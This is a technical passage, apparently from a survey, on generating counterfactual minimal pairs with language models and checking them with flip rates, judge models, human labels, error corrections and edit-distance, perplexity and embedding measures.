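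An earlier procedure, FLARE, has an extra step. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*, first asked the model for the "latent features" behind a label, such as tone or ambiguity. The model then listed the words associated with those features and changed a minimal set of them. Compared with the two-step version, this raised GPT-3.5's flip rate on film reviews from 79% to 86%, but it also raised the edit distance from 0.13 to 0.44. With GPT-4, the extra step raised the flip rate by less than one percentage point and roughly tripled the distance. A feature like tone is spread over many words, and the last prompt also allows the model to change the text's meaning. FLARE therefore seems a poor choice for minimal pairs. The specification for the sports review, for example, requires the editor to keep the tone,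 while FLARE may select tone as the feature to change.

Kalyvas and colleagues repeated the comparison between giving one instruction and listing the words first, using ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and natural language inference. Each model edited texts to change its own predictions. Listing the words first barely changed the average flip rate across models and tasks (62% to 63%), but lowered it from 94% to 83% for the largest Qwen model on film reviews. It also reduced the average edit distance on film reviews from 0.27 to 0.19. The researchers also measured the share of edits that fell inside passages people had marked as evidence for the label. On film reviews, listing the words first raised this share from 44% to 58% for the largest Llama model and from 54% to 60% for the largest Qwen model. Some of the remaining edits may have been necessary,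 since annotators can overlook evidence, but about 40% is a large share to leave unexplained in a minimal pair.

A model can list the words it will replace and still change others. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, had GPT-3.5 list the words it would replace before editing. In one case, it correctly listed only the false nickname of a railway station, but then wrote a sentence that began with "The echoes of colonialism", a phrase copied from the accompanying text. A program can catch this by comparing the original with the edit and rejecting any edit that changes an unlisted word.

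### Borrowing words from a text with the other label

Without further guidance, a model often makes the most obvious edit. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) give an example from natural language inference. The first text says that someone's taxes are "a hundred and thirty five", and the second says "My taxes are $135." When they asked GPT-3 to make the second contradict the first, it wrote "My taxes are not $135." If most contradictions in a dataset look like this, negation becomes a confound, as it did in the hand-written inference edits.

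CORE gives the model words from retrieved texts. Its retriever is a pair of BERT encoders that turn texts into vectors. Dixit and colleagues trained the encoders to place a text close to its hand-written counterfactual and far from its paraphrases. The retriever therefore looks for texts on a similar subject with the opposite label, whereas an ordinary search engine would return the paraphrases. For film reviews, it searches about 8 million sentences from reviews of films and businesses. A program reduces the results to keywords, and GPT-3 receives the original text, the keywords, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers.

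For the sentence about taxes, the retriever found a text about someone whose sister "spent over $2,000 on a computer that she'll probably never use". GPT-3 then wrote "My taxes are probably over $135." This avoids the negation, but it takes "probably" as well as "over" from the retrieved text, which makes the contradiction less definite. In a film review, the edit reused words from the retrieved phrase "one spectacular production": it included "this spectacular 5 minutes of Arnie" and changed "low class torture" to "high class production".

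The variety helps train classifiers. A sentiment classifier trained on IMDB reviews and CORE's edits scored 90.8% on short film-review sentences from another dataset, compared with 88.4% when the edits came from GPT-3 without retrieval. The variety can both help and hurt a probe, because different pairs are less likely to share the same off-target change, but each pair may contain more off-target changes.

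### Trying again until the label flips

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduces iFlip, which puts the editor in a loop with a classifier. The editor writes a version and the classifier labels it. If the label is the desired one, the loop stops. Otherwise the editor receives its failed attempt and feedback, then tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced its prediction, or the editor's own comments on its attempt.

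iFlip was compared with FIZLE's single instruction and two other methods. CGG shows the editor the most influential quarter of the words and some examples. Causal What-Ifs has the editor revise its own work without outside feedback. The table gives flip rates with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and BERT as the judge.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference, first text edited | Inference, second text edited |
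|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| CGG | 88.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 63.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| iFlip with comments | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |

On news text, iFlip had a higher flip rate than FIZLE but made larger changes. The similarity between original and edit, measured by comparing sentence vectors, was 0.53 for iFlip and 0.71 for FIZLE.

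Most of the gain seems to come from the extra attempts. With a smaller editor, OLMo 2 7B, a loop without feedback flipped 74% of the news items, while FIZLE's single attempt flipped 31%. Adding comments as feedback left the rate at 74%, and pointing the editor to randomly chosen words raised it to 79%. Stopping at the first success also matters, because later rounds sometimes undid a flip.

Like MiCE's search, a loop that keeps whatever edits a classifier accepts may select edits that exploit the classifier's quirks. One of Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggests that flip rates are a poor measure of edit quality. They trained sentiment classifiers on OLMo's edits and tested them on counterfactuals written by people. Edits made with comments had flipped 98% of predictions, but the classifier trained on them scored only 72%. Edits made with one measure of word influence had flipped 97%,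 and training on them gave 90%, close to the 91% from training on hand-written edits. The loop can still be used to make pairs for a probe, but a different judge should check the final edits.

### When the model can see its earlier answer

In studies of self-explanation, a model classifies a text, edits the text to change its own answer, and then classifies the edited text. The first answer can remain in the conversation during the editing, the final classification, or both.

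Kalyvas and colleagues added only the original exchange to their usual editing prompt, which already states the first label. The average flip rate rose from 62% to 65%, and this setting had the highest rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. The effect varied widely between models. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 82% to 96% for Llama 3.1 70B but fell from 94% to 85% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen 2.5 7B rewrote far more of the text, and its average edit distance rose from 0.27 to 0.51.

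When a model classifies its own edited text, the earlier conversation can distort the measured success rate. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to alter school mathematics problems so that the answer became a given number. Mistral Small 24B, altering the problems on a single instruction, never arrived at the requested number when it then solved them in a new conversation, but gave that number 86% of the time when the earlier exchange was still visible. The history contains the requested answer, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. On another dataset, the visible history lowered the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 9%. Anyone measuring a flip rate should therefore classify every edit in a new conversation.

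When a model edits a text to explain its own prediction, the edit can flip the prediction without changing the true label. In one of Kalyvas and colleagues' examples, the model must decide whether "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. It wrongly answers yes, then changes "animal" to "cat" and answers no. The edit counts as a success because the prediction flipped, although the correct answer was no both times.

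### Where the edits fail

In an early test across several tasks, Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to edit small training sets and measured whether the edits improved the pretrained models BERT and BART. The gain was about 11 percentage points for sentiment. The edits also helped with natural language inference. They helped on only some datasets for finding names in a text and for *relation extraction*, the task of naming the relation between two marked phrases. On TACRED, a relation dataset with 42 labels, the edits reduced performance by 4 points. GPT-3.5 itself scored only 22 out of 100 on TACRED, compared with 93% accuracy on sentiment, and a model that can't recognize a relation is unlikely to write a good example of it.

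Li and colleagues read 100 of the relation edits and found two main faults. The first was a label that put the two marked phrases in the wrong order. For example, GPT-3.5 changed a flight departing from an airport to one arriving at an airport, which was a good edit, but labeled the relation "Destination-Entity" instead of "Entity-Destination". The second was a new relation that didn't connect the two marked phrases. In a sentence where these were "charcoal" and "painters", the edit stated that the charcoal comes from beech and vine, which relates the charcoal to the wood, not the painters. GPT-3.5 also chose broad relations such as "Entity-Origin" too often as the new label, which left the edited dataset unbalanced.

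Changing a label and changing little are also separate skills. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models on hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan. Three of the models show how far they can diverge:

| Model | Produced an edit | Edit changed the decision | Edit distance of successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 33% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 90% | 0.30 |
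| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 84% | 0.14 |

The paper's text reports 89% to 100% validity for these edits, but its table lists those figures as the share of requests that produced any edit. Of the two larger models, Mistral changed the decision almost as often as Llama 3.3, with less than half as much editing.

On the mathematics problems, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time when given a single instruction. Listing the decisive parts of the problem first raised Mistral's success rate from 0% to over 70%, but no other model got above 10% that way. In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans, and later additions triple the weight, add 2 pounds and double the total, so the answer is 16. Llama 3.1 70B had to edit the problem so that the answer became 25. It changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and the model answered the new problem with 26.

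Asking for a minimal edit can make such failures more frequent. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave models descriptions with only a few features, such as a person's age and education, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. Because there were fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, they could collect a model's prediction for every one and look up the smallest change that would flip it. On average across seven models, 97% of the answers worked when they asked for any change that would alter the prediction, but only 36% did when they asked for the smallest such change. Without the request for a small change, the models often made larger changes than necessary. For example, when asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

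This result doesn't carry over directly to sentiment, because changing "worst" to "best" moves the text well past the boundary between negative and positive, so an editor doesn't have to locate that boundary exactly. The result matters more for properties that come in degrees, such as formality or confidence. For those, the prompt should name a definite target value, since text made "slightly more formal" may still not count as formal.

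Medical cases combine both difficulties. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six small and mid-sized models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam question that would make a different answer correct. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25%) succeeded. The best model, MedGemma 27B, succeeded 63% of the time. In one case, it had to double the dose of a drug given by weight, and it did so by changing only the patient's weight, from 50 to 100 kilograms. GPT-4o mini had to change the typical finding for a man with a bowel disease, but it changed theman into a woman, which was unrelated and left the correct answer the same. The low success rate partly reflects the set-up, because the target was the first of the other answers on the list, and for some questions no small change may make that answer correct.

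The strongest models tested in these studies are o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from 2025. Comparable flip rates and edit sizes don't seem to have been published for the frontier models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from *CoBe*, where flagship models of spring 2026 more often changed too much than too little. GPT-4 could already flip the sentiment of nearly every film review, so newer models probably can too, but it isn't known whether they leave the rest of the review unchanged.

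### Editing a text or writing both

A researcher who needs pairs for a probe can also ask a model to write both texts. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an agent to write 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word carrying the concept, such as gender. In *RARE* (2026), a model instead writes a shared opening for a factual sentence. The opening must stop just before the answer and fit both a true and a false answer, so the two texts are identical up to the last words. For instance, a statement about a landmark could stop just before the name of the city.

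Longer texts are harder to control. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses pairs of passages, each about 150 to 350 tokens long, that share a topic and register. Models from five families wrote candidates, and a pair was kept only if all the models involved agreed on its labels. This agreement makes it more likely that the target property differs, but it doesn't show whether the passages also differ in length, detail or structure.

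The loosest method is to write the examples for each class separately, without pairing them. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had models write 300 conversations per class this way. For one concept, whether a reply follows the user's instruction, the test set paired a good and a bad reply to the same request, so the topic gave no clue. Probes trained on conversations written from a general description of this concept reached an average score of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the test distribution itself. Checkervarty attributes most of the extra data this concept needs to the many ways a reply can fail, but did not test whether pairing the training data would have helped.

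| Method | What the two texts share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an existing text | All the words the editor leaves alone | Off-target edits, and traces of the editor in one text only |
| Edit one part and copy the rest | The copied part, word for word | Anything in the edited part |
| Write two endings for one opening | The whole opening | Length and familiarity of the endings |
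| Write two passages on one topic | Topic and register | Length, detail, structure and wording |
| Write each class separately | A general description of the task | Almost anything, including topic and format |

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used the second method for natural language inference. GPT-5-mini edited only the first text of each example, so the second text, such as "The boys are outside", appeared unchanged under both labels. GPT-5-mini and another judge model both had to approve each edit.

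If a model writes both texts instead of editing a human one, the difference between human and machine prose can't coincide with the target property. But the model may still write the two differently. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which has models write contrasting lists of clues to a concept, records a case where the positive list contained only nouns and the negative list contained prose definitions, so a probe could separate them by format alone. Invented texts may also be simpler and more typical than those the probe is later used on. If the probe has to work on real reviews, it's better to edit real reviews, provided that the originals include both positive and negative ones.

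## How can one verify that the target property changed?

A flip rate depends on the judge as well as the edits. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues compared judge models with people. When Llama 3 8B edited news items to change their topic, its flip rate was between 38% and 60% according to seven judge models, and 76% according to people. Published flip rates also differ partly because researchers count different things as a flip.

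### What counts as a flip

In *Truth or Twist?*, the label-flip rate of *N* edits is

flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *J*(*x*′ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ ],

where *y*ᵢ is the true label of an original text and *J*(*x*′ᵢ) is the label that the judge gives to its edit. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. For iFlip, Wang and colleagues replaced *y*ᵢ with the judge's own label for the original. To see why this matters, suppose that an editor returns every text unchanged. The iFlip formula gives a flip rate of zero, but the formula above gives the judge's error rate. Llama 3 8B scored only 51 out of 100 on SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, so it would count roughly half of the untouched examples as flipped.

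The iFlip formula has a different weakness, because it also counts changes in the wrong direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral 7B wrote pairs of responses, one that met a stated requirement and one that violated it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Across 493 valid pairs, the judge's verdict followed the intended change 38% of the time and went the opposite way 18%. Counting all changed verdicts would give 56%, but almost a third of those changes were in the wrong direction. The formula should therefore also require the judge to label the original correctly.

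With more than two classes, an edited text can also leave its old class without reaching the intended one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, measured a soft flip rate, which counts moves to any other class, and a hard flip rate, which counts only moves to the target class. They asked Gemma 3 4B to change the topic of Bible verses, with six possible topics. When the model edited German verses directly, the soft rate was 56% and the hard rate 41%. When it edited the English version and translated the result into German, the soft rate rose to 87% while the hard rate fell to 32%. The edit distance of the translated versions averaged eight times the length of the original, so some outputs must have been many times longer than the verses. A judge that picked one of the six topics at random would produce a soft rate of 83% and a hard rate of 17%. A high soft rate may therefore mean only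 that the editor ruined the text, which is why the hard rate is the one to report for minimal pairs.

Even a hard flip may be incomplete. In one example from *Truth or Twist?*, Llama 3 70B had to turn a baseball report into business news. It wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and that his team ended a losing streak in the stock market, but the team still beat the New York Mets 2-0. A judge model's written reasoning mentioned this conflict, but its final label was "business", so the edit counts as a flip. Half-changed texts are common when an editor works in a single pass. In tests of iFlip, Wang and colleagues found that the simpler methods often changed only some of the mentions of a person or organization.

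A single label can't reveal this problem, but two yes-or-no questions can.

| Does the text fit the new label? | Does it still fit the old one? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Complete flip |
| Yes | Yes | Half-changed |
| No | Yes | No flip |
| No | No | Another class, or an unclear text |

Only edits in the top row belong in a set of minimal pairs. Participants in *Truth or Twist?* could use an optional follow-up question to say that a text fitted several labels, but the flip rate used only their single best choice.

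### Comparing judges with people

In *Truth or Twist?*, five models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families edited texts with FIZLE, which lists the decisive words first, and with FLARE, which starts from features such as tone. The texts came from AG News (news items on four topics), SST-2 (positive and negative sentences from film reviews) and SNLI. Fifteen models served as judges, seven for each editor. Wang and colleagues classified each judge by its relationship to the editor, as the same model, a model from the same family, a distilled model or an independent one. A distilled judge has the editor's architecture and size, but its developers trained it further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Independent judges come from another family, and the researchers separated those fine-tuned on the dataset from those that weren't.

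The table gives the flip rates for one editor, Llama 3 70B with FIZLE.

| Relationship | Judge | Film-review sentences | News items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Llama 3 70B | 86% | 63% |
| Same family | Llama 3 8B | 83% | 66% |
| Distilled | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 84% | 61% |
| Independent, fine-tuned | BERT | 79% | 46% |
| Independent, fine-tuned | RoBERTa | 79% | 43% |
| Independent, not fine-tuned | Phi-4 14B | 85% | 64% |
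| Independent, not fine-tuned | Mistral Large | 74% | 53% |
| | People | 42% | 64% |

The human rates come from 90 native English speakers, who read 45 edits for each combination of editor, method and dataset. They labeled the texts without knowing which model had written them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers ranked the relationships by dividing how often each type of judge came closest to the human rate by how often it was furthest away. Independent judges without fine-tuning had the best ratio, 2.17, compared with 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned independent ones. But even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average.

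The fine-tuned judges, BERT and RoBERTa, did surprisingly poorly on edited news. They scored about 95 out of 100 on ordinary news items, higher than any other judge, but one of them was furthest from people's judgments in nine of the ten comparisons on edited news. The researchers suspect data contamination. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a classifier which names and phrases go with each topic in that dataset, and a small edit leaves most of them in place. Using an independent judge doesn't guarantee results close to people's either. Mistral Large was further from people's judgments than any other judge on all five sets of FLARE edits to SNLI.

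The direction of the error depended on the dataset. The paper describes the differences in its table as judge rate minus human rate, but the raw rates show that they are human rate minus judge rate. With that correction, model judges counted more flips than people did in 64 of 70 comparisons on SST-2, but fewer in 65 of 70 on AG News and in all 70 on SNLI. For sentiment edits, a model judge's flip rate is therefore likely to be too high, possibly by 20 points or more.

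The human rates also have weaknesses. With 45 edits, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. On SNLI, people found a flip in every one of 450 edits, which is hard to believe because readers often disagree on this task. The researchers suggest that inserted keywords swayed the participants. Careless answers can also count as flips. Somebody who picks one of four news topics at random will choose a different topic from the original 75% of the time, which is also the average human rate on AG News. The kappa rules out purely random answers, but the study is better evidence that judges and people disagree than that the judges are always wrong.

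Wang and colleagues also trained BERT on edits labeled by each judge. Labels from BERT and RoBERTa often produced the classifier that did best on ordinary news items, even though these judges agreed poorly with people on how to label edits. A gain in ordinary test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the edits are labeled correctly.

### When the judge shares the editor's mistakes

Suppose that 70 of 100 edits are valid, meaning that the edited text has the new value of the target property. A judge unrelated to the editor accepts 90% of valid edits and 20% of invalid ones. A second judge, prone to the same errors as the editor, also accepts 90% of valid edits but accepts 60% of invalid ones, because it misclassifies many of the texts that the editor got wrong.

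| | Unrelated judge | Judge with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits accepted | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Invalid edits accepted | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Reported flip rate | 69% | 81% |
| Share of accepted edits that are valid | 91% | 78% |

The judge with shared mistakes yields a higher flip rate but a worse dataset, so a researcher who chose between the two judges by flip rate would pick the worse one.

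A judge can report the correct share of valid edits and still misjudge many of them. Suppose 70 of 100 edits are valid, and the judge accepts 56 of the valid edits (80%) and 14 of the invalid ones (47%). It accepts 70 edits in total, which matches the true rate, but a fifth of those are invalid. *Truth or Twist?* compares rates, so it can't detect errors that cancel in this way. Comparing the judge's decision with people's decisions on each edit would reveal them.

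Retrying until the judge accepts an edit, as iFlip does, makes it more likely that an invalid edit gets through. For some texts, the editor may be unable to write a valid edit. If the judge accepts each failed attempt with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The judge's error rate on single attempts therefore understates how often invalid edits get through on the hardest texts.

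### More judges, or only confident ones

Adding a second judge works well if its errors are independent of the first judge's. Suppose that a researcher has 70 valid edits and 30 invalid ones, that each judge accepts 90% of valid edits and 20% of invalid ones, and that the researcher keeps only edits that both accept. If the judges' errors are independent, about 57 valid edits and one invalid edit remain. About 98% of the kept edits are then valid, but 13 valid edits are lost. If the judges make exactly the same errors, adding the second doesn't change which edits are kept.

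In practice, language models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave inference examples to nine models from seven families and compared their labels with the majority vote of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. No number of similar judges could raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On SNLI, the majority vote of the nine was right 78% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84% of the time. These figures are lower than they would be on typical examples, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree.

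Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between models from a single provider (0.40).

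Small open models made different errors from the frontier models. Adding five of them to six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. The increase in effective votes therefore overstates the benefit of a mixed panel, and a researcher with one strong judge may gain more from comparing its judgments with people's than from adding weaker judges.

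Another option is to keep only edits for which the judge gives the new label a high probability, for example at least 0.9. Requiring several judges to be unanimous works in a similar way. In Kohli's results on MNLI, another inference dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 examples. They were right on 91% of these, compared with 72% for the majority vote on the full set. Keeping only the unanimous examples would have discarded about two-thirds of the data and still let through 29 wrong labels.

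Discarding low-confidence cases also skews the edited set. A judge may assign equally low confidence to a botched edit and to a good edit that expresses a mild opinion, such as "it was fine, on the whole", so a threshold removes both. The remaining edits express stronger opinions than the originals, which changes what a probe can learn from them. It is better to have people review the uncertain cases, or at least to report how many were dropped and from which class.

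### Human labels and a corrected flip rate

To check a judge, annotators should label a random sample of all the edits, including ones the judge rejected. Labeling only accepted edits can show how many of them are invalid, but not how many valid edits the judge rejected. The annotators shouldn't know the target label, the judge's verdict or which texts are edits, so some originals should be mixed in. At least two annotators should read each text, and they should be able to answer "both" or "neither". Otherwise they have to give half-changed texts a single label, which hides the incomplete edits.

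The same sample can correct the flip rate for all the edits. Let *θ* be the true share of valid edits and *p* the share that the judge accepts. The judge's *sensitivity* *q*₁ is the share of valid edits it accepts, and its *specificity* *q*₀ is the share of invalid edits it rejects. The accepted edits consist of correctly accepted valid ones and wrongly accepted invalid ones, so

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*).

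Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The correction recovers the true rate of 0.70 for both judges in the example. For the unrelated judge, it gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.70. For the judge with shared mistakes, it gives (0.81 + 0.4 − 1) / (0.4 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.70.

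Correcting for the judge's errors also restores the true gap between editors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. The unrelated judge would accept 41% of all edits from an editor that gets 30% right, and 69% from one that gets 70% right, so a gap of 40 percentage points would shrink to 28.

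Errors in the estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁ carry over into the corrected rate. Dividing by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 magnifies them, especially for a poor judge, because this number is then small. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use lets us compare the correction with simply counting valid edits in the human sample. The comparison here assumes 200 human labels, a true rate of 70% and so many judged edits that sampling error in *p* is negligible.

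| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the human labels, ignore the judge | ±6.4 points |
| Correct the unrelated judge | ±6.6 points |
| Correct the judge with shared mistakes | ±17 points |

The correction doesn't improve the estimate here, even with the good judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 87% before the correction beats a plain count at this true rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes about chatbot answers and found none good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. So for a single flip rate, a plain count of 200 human labels will often do just as well and is harder to get wrong.

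The correction is more useful when a good judge has to label far more cases than people can. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming its error rates were the same there.

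That assumption can fail badly when a judge's errors are measured on one editor and the correction is applied to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example with answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying a shared correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The human sample should therefore cover each editor separately, and also each direction of editing, since a judge may recognize a review that has turned negative more reliably than one that has turned positive.

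A researcher who learns from a corrected rate that 78% of the accepted pairs are valid knows that about a fifth are mislabeled, but not which ones. If the dataset is small, people can find them by reading every pair. At the speed of Polyjuice's crowd workers, two people could each label 1,000 inference edits in under three hours, though whole film reviews would take longer.

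## What do limits on edit size and fluency catch, and what do they miss?

An edited text can have the right label even if the edit changed much else. Two easy checks measure how much of the text changed and how natural the result sounds. They catch obvious failures, such as an editor that writes a new review or breaks the grammar, but they don't show whether a particular change was needed to alter the target property.

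### Five measures on one pair

Suppose an editor has to change the surgeon's attitude in "The surgeon praised the nurse" from favorable to unfavorable, and returns "The surgeon sued the nurse." The survey by Wang and colleagues lists five measures that suit such a pair. *Word edit distance* is divided here by the length of the original. *Syntactic tree distance* is the number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's. *Embedding similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the vectors *u* and *v* that a neural network produces for the two sentences. It is calculated as (*u*·*v*) / (|*u*||*v*|) and equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

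The other two measure fluency. A language model gives each word *x*ᵢ a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of *n* words is

exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ),

which is the geometric mean of 1/*p*. The *masked-loss ratio* uses a model that sees the words on both sides of a gap. The model guesses each word in turn while that word is hidden, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct word. The ratio is the average loss for the edit divided by the average loss for the original, so 1 means that the two are equally predictable.

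| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word edit distance | 1 substitution / 5 words | 0.2 |
| Syntactic tree distance | Both trees: article, noun, verb, article, noun | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 1): 8 / (√10 × √11) | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | Original: 1/10, 1/1000, 1/500, 1/2, 1/50. Edit: 1/10, 1/1000, 1/2000, 1/2, 1/100 | 55 before, 83 after |
| Masked-loss ratio | 3.0 / 2.4 | 1.25 |

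The first two results need only the sentences and a grammar. The other three depend on a model, so the table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. The vector components stand for the hospital setting, the surgeon's attitude and legal matters.

### Small edits with side effects, and large ones without

An edit distance of 0.2 is the lowest possible for a successful edit of this sentence, but suing someone involves lawyers and courts, so the edit also shifts the topic toward law. If an editor often expressed hostility through lawsuits, a probe for attitude could learn to detect legal topics. "The surgeon criticized the nurse" avoids this problem but has the same edit distance and tree distance as the lawsuit edit.

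A large edit can still be clean. "The nurse was praised by the surgeon" takes two substitutions and two insertions, for an edit distance of 0.8. In a simple grammar, the tree distance is 4, because the passive adds an auxiliary verb, a preposition and the two phrases that contain them. If the target property is grammatical voice, the edit is about as clean as possible, since the surgeon still praises the nurse. An edit distance limit of 0.5 would reject this edit and accept the lawsuit edit.

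*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses the passive in this way to test whether AI reviewers respond to a paper's reasoning or to its surface. The researchers put 40% of a paper's paragraphs into the passive, which should leave the research unchanged. They also made edits meant to damage the reasoning. Asked separately about each point, annotators judged that 90% of these edits did damage it and that 79% were minimal. Unlike the five measures, a person can judge whether a change was necessary.

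### Why one limit doesn't suit every text

*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for counterfactual editors, reports edit distance as a raw count of tokens. Crowd workers' successful edits changed an average of 25 tokens in film reviews and 4 in inference examples. A cap of ten tokens would therefore reject the typical human edit of a review but let an editor replace every word of the sentence about the surgeon.

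Dividing the number of changes by text length removes this problem but can make the limit too strict for short texts. A cap of 0.1 allows 23 changes in a 230-word review but none in a five-word sentence, so even substituting "criticized" would fail. The number of words that must change depends on how often the text expresses the target property. A long plot summary with one verdict at the end may need a single substitution, while a short rant may need changes in every sentence.

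Perplexity has a similar weakness. If an editor replaces a word with one that is 1,000 times less probable, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of a five-word sentence rises by a factor of about 4 (1000^(1/5)). The perplexity of a 230-word review rises by a factor of only about 1.03 (1000^(1/230)). A long text with one nonsensical word can easily pass a perplexity limit, so it is useful to score the changed part separately as well, as Polyjuice's filter does.

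When the smallest edit that would work is known, a better measure is *excess distance*, which Mayne and colleagues define as the size of an edit minus the size of that smallest edit. On their house descriptions, o3's edits overshot by 42% of the largest possible distance on average when the prompt didn't ask for a small change. When it did, o3's successful edits overshot by 1%, but most of its edits failed.

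*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) applies the same idea to programs with a known minimal repair. GPT-5.5 fixed 82% of them, but its excess distance was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Ordinary prose rarely has a known smallest edit, since careful people disagree about where to change a review. The nearest substitute is to have people edit a sample of the texts and compare their edit distances with the automatic editor's on each text.

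### What embedding similarity rewards

Embedding similarity seems to solve the problem of the passive sentence, because it compares meanings instead of words. But the target property is part of the meaning, so the measure also penalizes the change that the edit is supposed to make. Suppose that the original's vector is *c* + *t*, where *t* represents the target property and *c*, at right angles to it, represents everything else. An ideal edit reverses *t* and leaves *c* alone. Its similarity to the original is

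(|*c*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*c*|² + |*t*|²),

which is below 1 whenever *t* isn't zero. With the vectors from the table, "criticized" becomes (3, −1, 0) and scores 0.80. "The surgeon defended the nurse in court" keeps the favorable attitude and adds the law, so its vector is (3, 1, 1) and it scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would accept this failed edit and reject the ideal one. Real encoders don't keep properties on separate axes, but the ideal edit loses similarity in any encoder that registers the target property.

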